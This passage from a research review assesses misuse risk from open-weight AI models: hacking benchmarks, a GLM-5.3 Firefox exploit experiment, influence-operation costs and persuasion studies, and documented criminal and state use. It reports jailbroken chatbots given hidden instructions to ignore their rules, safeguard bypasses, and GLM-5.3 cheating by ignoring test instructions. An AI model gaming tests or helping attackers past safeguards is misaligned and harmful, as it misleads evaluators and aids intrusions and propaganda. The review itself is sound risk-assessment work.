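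The open-weight models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each open-weight model was also paired with an Opus model and compared on the narrow tasks that both always solved. In the first pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the second, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Actual costs may differ because AISI did not buy computing for the open-weight models from their developers.

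Price matters because spending more on a run gets a model further. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and found a relationship of roughly this form:

performance ≈ a + b × log(computing spent)

Each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no point at which this stopped, so a score at 100 million tokens is not the highest a model can reach. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although 70 runs that all stall early may be less useful than one that doesn't.

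*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used different tests and also found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. This agreement makes the shorter lag more believable. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on rented servers. It turned off the external safeguards on the closed models so that refusals would not lower their scores. One test, ExploitBench, has 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and gives partial credit for each stage a model reaches in building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The other is a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

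| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag challenges |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

When closed models improve suddenly, a lag measured in months can understate how much less capable open-weight models are. In the table, GLM-5.2 came out only about two months after Mythos Preview but scored little more than a third as much on ExploitBench. The gap also depends on the kind of work, and open-weight models seem to have caught up sooner at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws.

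CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused to work on building exploits when the request didn't state a malicious purpose.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model reached step 17 of 32 on average in The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, had averaged 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven of ten.

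The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They noted that the range is easier to attack than a real network because nobody defends it, setting off an alert has no consequences, and its designers built in a path to the goal. Kimi K3 was weaker at exploits. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

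GLM-5.3 followed in August. CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it had more than twice its predecessor's ability to develop exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular set it 13 attack scenarios with multiple stages. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, as AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports. (Beam completed none of the long scenarios that Irregular gave it.)

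In other tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. Pogorelec (2026) describes this as cheating in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A model that finds a shortcut can score well without the skill the test is supposed to measure. However, Irregular observed the violations separately from the attack scenarios, so they are not by themselves a reason to doubt the three completed attacks.

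According to Z AI's page for *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. The model's scores on exploitation tests more than doubled as a result. OpenAI, by contrast, had gained almost nothing when it gave gpt-oss extra training in hacking. If further training can add as much as it did for GLM-5.3, a test of published weights may be a poor guide to what a well-funded group could later turn them into. A government might be able to match Z AI's training, though a criminal gang probably could not.

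People disagree about how close GLM-5.3 is to the best closed models. Lambert treats it as having reached the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Counting back from August, that would put GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models that came before Mythos Preview. Both could be partly right, since the index combines many tests and GLM-5.3 may match Mythos Preview on some and trail it on others.

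Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the capabilities available to malicious people, but also helps defenders. Anthropic, which develops Claude, competes with Z AI, which develops GLM, but the result is consistent with CAISI's earlier finding that GLM-5.2 did not refuse to build exploits.

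Moonshot announced that it had reduced the offensive hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). But based on Moonshot's early test scores, Epoch AI's researchers thought the model might still be stronger than GLM-5.3 at attacking browsers.

### Epoch AI's browser experiment

Most of these tests use practice targets, but in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 attack real, up-to-date versions of Firefox in an offline environment. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before most users receive the update. During that interval, known as the patch gap, an attacker who works out what the fix repairs can target users who don't have the update yet.

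Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 some simple tools, the current version of Firefox and only the information that was public when that version came out, then let it work for up to 48 hours without further help. As KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains, Mozilla describes security fixes as routine improvements, so GLM-5.3 had to work out which changes fixed security flaws. It produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest took 12 hours, and each cost about $1,000 in computing. No company hosting the model intervened.

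This is the strongest evidence so far that an open-weight model can do serious offensive work alone, but the six successes are not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw revealed by a published fix with the same second flaw, which was not yet public. Epoch AI reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so future attacks of this kind should be harder.

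The $1,000 also covers only the attack itself, after all the preparation was done. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early experiments and building a realistic environment. A real attacker could avoid some of that spending but not all of it. Epoch AI spent about the same amount again trying to attack Chrome and failed, but it does not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or stronger models.

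Ament and colleagues say that few attackers could previously exploit the patch gap, because doing so took considerable time and expertise or access to a restricted model. This seems plausible, but the experiment did not measure it. To estimate GLM-5.3's uplift, researchers would need to know how often hackers of a given skill could produce the same attack in two days without the model.

### Test scores and existing hacking tools

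A model can score high and still provide very little uplift if existing tools can do the same task. For example, it may break into a practice machine through an old flaw for which Metasploit contains a ready-made attack. The same model might earn an equal score by exploiting a flaw with no published attack, which would provide far more uplift. Researchers could distinguish these cases by running conventional tools on the same targets.

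Many practice attacks also leave out the parts that stop real attackers. The Last Ones starts after the attacker has a foothold, and the Firefox attack, as Lambert pointed out, still needs victims. Security staff are another obstacle. Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten on the range, where failure costs nothing but computing, so an attacker who kept trying would eventually get through. Now suppose that every failed attempt on a real network carried a 30% chance of discovery, and that discovery ended the attack. His overall chance would be:

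0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 27%

That figure applies to a single target. A criminal who does not care which company he robs can move on to the next, and cheap open-weight models make it easy to try many. This is one reason the same test result may be alarming for small businesses with unpatched systems and much less so for a well-defended bank.

The attacker's skill still seems to matter. In June 2026 Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs researchers had found in use were not very good. He thought attackers were not yet able to use the models well enough to do what they wanted. He said this before GLM-5.3 came out, and more autonomous models should require less skill to use.

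Tests can also underestimate uplift. A model that fails to complete an attack may still save an expert days of work on the hardest step, and a cyber range test that measures only how far the model gets alone would miss this. The experts in Wan and colleagues' study gained nothing from Llama 3, but they used an old model as a chatbot for an hour.

### A trial with a late-2026 open model

A new human trial would need to use an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and to run it as an agent, because chatbot trials mostly measure whether people can follow advice. Participants would also need several days to learn the tools before the test.

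The control group should have internet access and conventional hacking software. Another group should have an older open-weight model, and another should have a closed service with its safeguards on. Participants should range from beginners to working security professionals, because RAND's results suggest that the gains differ by skill and the most dangerous attackers are not beginners.

RAND's challenges would no longer be suitable. Nearly everyone failed the harder ones in 2025, but agents now solve them all, so most participants with an agent would probably succeed and the trial could not distinguish a good model from a better one. Sperisen and colleagues recommend using networks with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although they note that these are much more complex and expensive to build. Some of the defenders should also have AI models. Otherwise the trial would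 measure how much a new model helps attackers but not how much it helps defenders.

The researchers should record time, cost and how often the defenders noticed an attack, as well as success. They would also need far more people than RAND recruited. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%, a trial needs about 200 people in each group, so four groups at a single skill level would need about 800. Researchers could reduce the cost by first running the agents alone against the defended network many times, then recruiting people only for the tasks on which the models' results varied.

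Speed would be the hardest requirement to meet. RAND's first participants started in September 2025, and by the time the results came out in May 2026, agents could solve every challenge in the trial.

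## Influence operations: cost and persuasiveness

An influence operation is a covert, organised campaign to shift public opinion or political behaviour. A language model could make the campaign's messages cheaper to write or more persuasive, but the messages still have to reach people who will pay attention. Researchers have estimated large savings on writing, and in experiments with paid participants, even a small open-weight model changed people's stated opinions. There is much less evidence that models help propagandists attract an audience.

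### The cost of writing posts

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared two ways of producing short social media posts. Either paid workers write every post, or a model drafts the posts and the workers check them and throw away the bad ones. The cost of one usable post is:

written by hand: w / L

drafted by a model: (w / (α × L) + c) / p

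Here w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts a worker can write in an hour. A worker can produce and check a draft α times faster than write a post, and running the model costs c per draft. A share p of the drafts is good enough to use, and the formula divides by p because the operation also pays for the drafts it discards.

Musser took wages and output mainly from job advertisements and news reports about Russian propaganda companies. The middle values of Musser's ranges are a wage of $5.47 an hour, 15 handwritten posts an hour, a sixfold speed-up with a model and a running cost of about one cent per draft. A handwritten post then costs 5.47 / 15, or 36.5 cents. If three-quarters of the model's drafts are usable, a post costs (5.47 / 90 + 0.01) / 0.75, or 9.4 cents, which would save the operation $2.7 million over ten million posts. Averaging over the full ranges instead, Musser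 put the saving at about $3 million, with a plausible range from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Ten million posts is realistic for a state, since by Musser's count Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each posted more than that on Twitter before 2022.

On average, a model starts to save money once about a quarter of its drafts are usable. This threshold is low enough that even the open-weight models of 2023 may have met it.

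### Open models and monitored services

A company that runs a closed model can look for propagandists among its users and shut their accounts. In Musser's cost model, each shutdown costs the operation $6.84 at the middle values, for the time a worker spends regaining access. The table adds this cost to the example and compares the closed service with a slightly worse open-weight model.

| How the operation produces its posts | Cost per usable post | Cost of ten million |
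|---|---|---|
| Workers write them | 36.5 cents | $3.65 million |
| Closed model, 75% usable, no monitoring | 9.4 cents | $0.94 million |
| Closed model, 75% usable, one shutdown per 1,000 drafts | 10.3 cents | $1.03 million |
| Closed model, 75% usable, one shutdown per 100 drafts | 18.6 cents | $1.86 million |
| Open-weight model, 70% usable | 10.1 cents | $1.01 million |

If no open-weight model existed, good monitoring could wipe out the whole $2.7 million saving and send the operation back to writing by hand. It would take about three shutdowns per 100 drafts. With the open-weight model available, the operation switches as soon as shutdowns cost it more than the difference in quality, which is only about $70,000 over ten million posts. Musser likewise estimates that an open model 90% as good as the closed one keeps the cost that monitoring can impose below $250,000. (Elsewhere the paper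 gives an average of $740,000 for the 75% and 70% pair in the table, but its formula yields only about $100,000 over the stated ranges.)

How much openness adds therefore depends on how well companies police their services. The open-weight model saves the operation about $850,000 compared with a service that shuts it down once per 100 drafts, but only about $24,000 if the shutdowns come once per 1,000. Musser did not estimate how often real services catch propagandists. An operation that already had the older open-weight model, with its 70% rate, would also save little, about $70,000, by switching to a new one that reached 75%.

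States also have little reason to train their own propaganda models, so published weights give them and other propagandists a model that few would build themselves. Musser assumed that training a custom model would cost $4.6 million and that an operation could fine-tune a published one for $600 to do nearly as well. On those assumptions, the custom model would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts.

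Running a model has become much cheaper since 2023, but this alone hardly changes the cost of a usable post. If the running cost fell from one cent to nothing, a usable post would cost 8.1 cents instead of 9.4, with the remaining cost being wages for checking drafts. Better models matter more. If every draft were also usable, the cost would fall to 6.1 cents, and an operation that trusted the model enough to stop checking would save the wages too. The price of running the model would determine how much an operation could afford to post only in that case.

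Musser's cost model covers only the writing. Musser notes that some operations may spend more on maintaining fake accounts and finding places to post than on writing. Propagandists also may not choose the cheapest method. Russian operations made little use of faked video for years after the technology appeared. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal messages, apparently by accident. Their operators seem to have preferred a convenient closed service to an open-weight model.

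### Persuasion in experiments

The early evidence on persuasiveness comes from GPT-3, a closed OpenAI model. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles it wrote with real propaganda making the same claims. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the claims. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version. Compared with no article, GPT-3 was highly persuasive, but compared with what propagandists were already writing, it added nothing except speed. (Musser, citing an earlier version of the study, notes that light editing could make GPT-3's articles more persuasive than the originals.)

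A chatbot can also reply to a reader's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, some open-weight and some closed, for an average of nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Unlike the internet-only control in the biology trials, this comparison measures how much a model changes people's views, but not how much more it changes them than a human propagandist would.

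Larger models were more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in the computing used for training adding about 1.6 points. The researchers then tried to make two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, more persuasive. Fine-tuning them on about 9,000 successful conversations made no significant difference. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which replies would change someone's mind, had Llama write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one that scored highest. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's effect from about six points to nine, level with or slightly above the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

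This is probably the most important persuasion result for open-weight misuse, because a model of that size can run on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems outside any developer's safeguards. But the model that chose the replies was itself a fine-tuned GPT-4o, so the experiment did not show that someone could do this with open-weight models alone. The researchers had also trained it on more than 56,000 conversations in which they had measured changes of opinion, and few propagandists have such data. The best closed model, a later version of GPT-4o, was still more persuasive, moving people by 11.8 points without any help in choosing its replies.

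The models persuaded people mainly by supplying information. Each extra factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But when the researchers told the larger Llama to invent facts, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison with humans. It tested six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no open-weight ones. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had spent about eight hours researching the issues and could win cash prizes. The debaters shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. The models also changed opinions more than professional canvassers did, and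 in a separate test Claude Opus 4.6 raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did.

The models' advantage came from how much they could write. They sent an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their replies, the models did no better than coached debaters. Open-weight models can also write quickly and at length, so they may share much of this advantage. The 2026 study did not test any, however.

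*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 responses in total. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

A propagandist who wants people to act may need to do more than change their stated beliefs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note in the 2026 comparison with experts that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at producing political action. The model that changes opinions most in a test may therefore not be the best at getting people to sign a petition.

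Open and closed models could eventually differ more in what they refuse to do than in skill. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had several leading models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. With their ordinary safeguards, the models could raise or lower belief, though GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. Telling models to use only accurate information also greatly reduced their power to mislead. If most closed services adopted such limits and enforced them well, propagandists would gain more from an open-weight model whose refusals they could remove. That gain is small as long as other closed models will still promote conspiracy theories when asked.

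### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a real operation, DC Weekly, which looked like an American news site but belonged to a network that spread pro-Kremlin stories. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, with small changes. Around 20 September it began using AI to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. One article carried a note crediting OpenAI's GPT-3, and others contained fragments of the operators' prompts, such as a request to favour Republicans and show Democrats in a negative light.

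Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the site began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had before a two-month slowdown that preceded the change. The researchers didn't use the slowdown as the baseline because that would have exaggerated the increase. The site also covered more subjects. The operators could now use AI to give a mainstream article a hostile slant, whereas earlier they had needed sources that already had one.

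The researchers tested persuasiveness by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their claims. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Goldstein and colleagues had found much the same in their experiment with GPT-3. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that the AI writing of that time let propagandists publish more but did not make each article more persuasive.

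The operators may have changed other things in September 2023, so AI might not account for all of the extra output. The baseline is also unusual. Musser compared AI with paid writers, but DC Weekly's operators had been copying articles, which is cheaper still. AI seems to have helped them by making articles easy to rewrite, and the leaked fragments suggest that it also helped them choose articles by scoring their importance.

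DC Weekly's most successful story was a false claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, as did members of the US Congress. Wack and colleagues think the site's rewritten news served mainly to make invented stories like this one look as though they came from a real newspaper. A model that writes such filler is useful to an operation even if no single article changes anyone's mind.

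The operators used a closed model for all of this. Some propaganda networks have since run open-weight models themselves, but the DC Weekly case is evidence only of what a monitored service added.

### Distribution and attention

Before an influence operation can change someone's mind, it has to get that person to see and take in its message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) calls this step "receive" and separates it from "accept", in which the message persuades. Most experiments pay people to take in the message, so they measure only whether it persuades them.

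Suppose, as an invented example, that an operation puts a chatbot in front of a million people and one in a thousand talks to it. If the chatbot wins over 6% of them, it gains 60 supporters, while one that wins over 9% gains 90. If one person in a hundred talked to the weaker chatbot, it would gain 600. A better model therefore adds few supporters when few people talk to it, though even a small improvement can add many when the audience is huge.

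Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion closer to ordinary life. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group had a custom-built chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The abstract does not name the model behind the custom-built chatbot.

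Anyone could alter an open-weight model to slip political arguments into its answers and offer it as a free assistant. The result suggests that this would achieve little, at least on an economic policy that people rarely bring up. A one-point shift could still decide a close election, but the operation would first have to get most voters to use its assistant.

Changes in opinion also fade. Five to ten months after their comparison of models with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An influence operation would probably have to reach the same people repeatedly to maintain its effect.

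People who think AI has added little to propaganda rely on findings like these. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that models are persuasive but argues that turning this into real influence may be harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI persuasion is working outside studies, even though every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the technology. That is a reasonable challenge to the more alarming forecasts, but a covert operation's effect on opinion is hard to measure even after it is exposed. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, and that researchers still debate what it achieved.

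The campaign reached that audience without language models, so a shortage of text evidently did not limit it. But it took 400 people to produce almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its peak, and a group that could never hire that many might now produce a similar amount with language models. The group would still need accounts that social media companies did not remove.

Cheaper writing could itself increase influence through repetition, because people are more inclined to believe a claim they have seen several times. Propagandists have long exploited this by posting one message from many accounts, but identical wording helps investigators find the accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* considers what happens when AI rewords the message each time. Repetition can work even if no single version is persuasive, so the tests of articles and conversations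 would not measure this effect. An early open-weight model could probably do the rewording, and if an operator ran it himself, no service would be watching for thousands of requests to rephrase the same claim.

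## Which models malicious actors are known to use

Hackers, fraudsters and propagandists have used both open-weight and closed models. The most detailed accounts of hacking involve closed models, while open-weight models appear mainly in propaganda and in chatbots sold to criminals. This pattern may reflect who can observe the attackers more than which models they prefer. It is even harder to tell whether open-weight models have changed how much damage attackers do.

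### The documented cases

Most of what is known comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned, and from security companies and agencies that examine malware. The table lists some of the best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026. The last column describes what the model appears to have contributed, but none of the investigators had a control group.

| Who | Model | How they reached it | What it appears to have added |
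|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to Russian military intelligence | Qwen2.5-Coder (open-weight) | Hugging Face's online service | Wrote commands for infected computers |
| CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network | Altered Llama 3 (open-weight, likely) | Its own servers | Rewrote news articles without relying on Western companies |
| Chinese law-enforcement propagandists | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 (open-weight, unconfirmed) | Their own computers | Monitoring, translation and writing |
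| Sellers of criminal chatbots | Mixtral (open-weight) and Grok (closed) | Self-hosting possible for Mixtral; xAI's service for Grok | Phishing emails, malicious code and hacking lessons |
| Russian-speaking spies | Claude (closed) | Anthropic's service | Rebuilt malware after security software detected it |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal group | Claude (closed) | Accounts and stolen credentials | Faster theft from many victims |
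| A French-speaking activist | Claude (closed) | Stolen credentials | Let one person attack dozens of organisations |
| Makers of the Android malware PROMPTSPY | Gemini (closed) | Google's service | Operated the victim's phone |
| Criminals planning a mass attack | Unidentified | Unknown | Helped find and exploit an unknown flaw |

### Hackers and malware

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found malware called LAMEHUG in emails to government officials. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it sent written task descriptions to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder and ran the commands the model returned. According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, CERT-UA linked the malware with moderate confidence to APT28, a group tied to Russian military intelligence. *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, describes it as the first known malware to query language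 models during an attack.

The hackers had LAMEHUG reach Qwen through Hugging Face instead of running the model themselves, so a company could have cut off the requests, as the developer of a closed model could. The task descriptions were also fixed in advance, which suggests that the hackers could have written the commands in advance too. IBM's security researchers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*, thought that generating commands with a model could let attackers change tactics without sending new malware and make the malware harder to detect. The fixed descriptions left LAMEHUG little room to change tactics, but commands that vary from one infection to the next might still be harder for security software to recognise.

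A month later the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. PromptLock used the smaller of OpenAI's gpt-oss models to write its attack code. Two days later ESET learned that it was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The Hacker News (2025) carried ESET's correction. PromptLock therefore shows that an open-weight model can write attack code for ransomware, but it isn't evidence that criminals have used one to do so.

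iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* puts the cost of a complete attack at about 70 cents through commercial services, and suggests that open models could help less sophisticated criminals by removing this cost. But 70 cents would hardly deter an extortionist. An open-weight model would help him more because no company could refuse his requests or close his account.

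The fullest accounts of AI-assisted hacking concern closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Russian-speaking spies targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected with Ukraine or military drones. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including political parties and media organisations, and gained access to at least 14.

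Anthropic believes that campaigns like these would previously have required teams of skilled people. That may be true, but Anthropic could not observe what these attackers would have done without Claude, and it found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. OpenAI (2025), which had reported on more than 40 abusive networks since February 2024, also found that attackers used its models to speed up familiar methods. Google's findings on state hackers are similar. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes Iranian and North Korean groups that used AI to research their targets, which they could already do with search engines.

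Some attackers went to considerable trouble to use closed models. The activist ran his campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid AI service. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers linked to China who pooled accounts from several AI companies, and others who tried to automate registering and cancelling premium accounts. They could have avoided this work if an open-weight model had worked as well for them.

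Stolen keys also offer some of the advantages of an open-weight model, since the victim pays for the computing and the attacker's requests appear under the victim's name. However, Anthropic's cases end in August 2026, the month that GLM-5.3, a much stronger open-weight model, came out, and Google published its report in May. Both are therefore weak evidence about which models hackers have chosen since GLM-5.3 became available.

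One of Google's most serious cases could involve either an open-weight or a closed model. Criminals planned a mass attack using a flaw in a popular administration tool that the tool's maker did not know about. The flaw let anyone with a valid password bypass two-factor authentication. Google was highly confident that AI had helped the criminals, partly because their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It did not think they had used Gemini, but it did not identify the model. Google warned the tool's maker and may have prevented the attack.

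### Chatbots sold to criminals

Criminals who don't want to set up a model can buy access to one. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* traces this trade to WormGPT, which appeared in June 2023 and ran on an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Later sellers reused the name. One version ran on the closed model Grok and another on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Both sellers used existing models and gave them hidden instructions to ignore their rules.

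The Record reports that the service typically costs €60 to €100 a month, or €5,000 for a private installation. Buyers are probably paying for convenience, since anyone can download Mixtral for free. A service built on Mixtral is harder to shut down because the seller can run the model on his own servers. With Grok, the company behind the model could look for the hidden instructions and cancel the seller's access. Cato Networks (2025), a security company, found another criminal service, Nytheon AI, that combined several open-weight models for different kinds of work.

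*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied the supply of open models without safeguards. Testing hundreds of thousands of models was impractical, so the researchers traced how 17,104 models on Hugging Face were derived from one another and from harmful training datasets. They classified 11,598 as uncensored. They checked a random sample of 84 of these and found that all were uncensored, which suggests that few of the classifications were wrong.

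That total measures availability, and most people who download these models may have no criminal purpose. It includes the original Mistral 7B, which came without safeguards and had more than 19 million downloads. Lin and colleagues found a much smaller visible trade, with 52 web applications built on uncensored models and 32 related listings on three underground forums, mostly for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced forum members also taught newcomers how to build their own alternatives to WormGPT. Someone who follows that advice no longer needs a seller, so the listings probably understate private use.

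### Propaganda networks

The best evidence that a malicious group runs its own open-weight model concerns CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, reports that the network created more than 300 sites in the first part of 2025. The report concludes that CopyCop was probably using altered versions of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, on servers that Russian military intelligence reportedly helped fund.

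Investigators inferred this from the operators' mistakes and public remarks. Articles contained stray messages from the model, including one that gave a training cutoff date roughly matching Llama's. John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, showed a French television crew a script that called software for running models locally. He had also complained that Western models were not good at amplifying Russian news, which would be a reason to retrain one.

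Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) had already found CopyCop using AI extensively in early 2024. If CopyCop later switched to its own servers, it gained independence from AI companies more than a new ability to produce articles. Recorded Future saw only marginal improvements in CopyCop's methods and thought the altered models were probably holding it back. The models had trouble following formatting instructions, and some of their requests for clarification ended up in published articles. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

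Similar operations have also used closed models. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but attracted little visible engagement.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later he asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. His other reports described teams using DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

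An open-weight model may have written the plan that ChatGPT had refused to write, but human operators could also have written it. One of the user's reports mentioned 300 operators in a single province. The operation had little visible success. OpenAI found videos with single-digit view counts, and by the user's own account, fewer than 150 of one unit's more than 50,000 posts received over 300 shares or comments.

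OpenAI also found six posts that a Russian operation had generated with a single ChatGPT request. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. For operations like these, audience size seems to matter more than which model writes the posts.

### Terrorist use

Counter-terrorism researchers have logged more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI gave operational help. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. Those deaths can't all be attributed to AI, because some of the attackers might have succeeded without it. The totals also don't separate open-weight models from closed ones.

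No major terrorist attack is known to have depended on a language model. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats the first such attack with cyber, biological or chemical weapons as a future event and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how it might happen.

A terrorist might prefer to run an open-weight model on his own computer because no company could monitor him or cut him off. His activity would then also be missing from companies' reports. But many attackers are careless or in a hurry, and a chatbot already on their phone is easier to use. The public record does not show which option attackers usually choose.

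### What the reports miss

AI companies have usage records only for models they run themselves, so the number of known cases depends on how visible each kind of use is, as well as how common it is:

known open cases / known closed cases = (actual open cases × chance of discovery) / (actual closed cases × chance of discovery)

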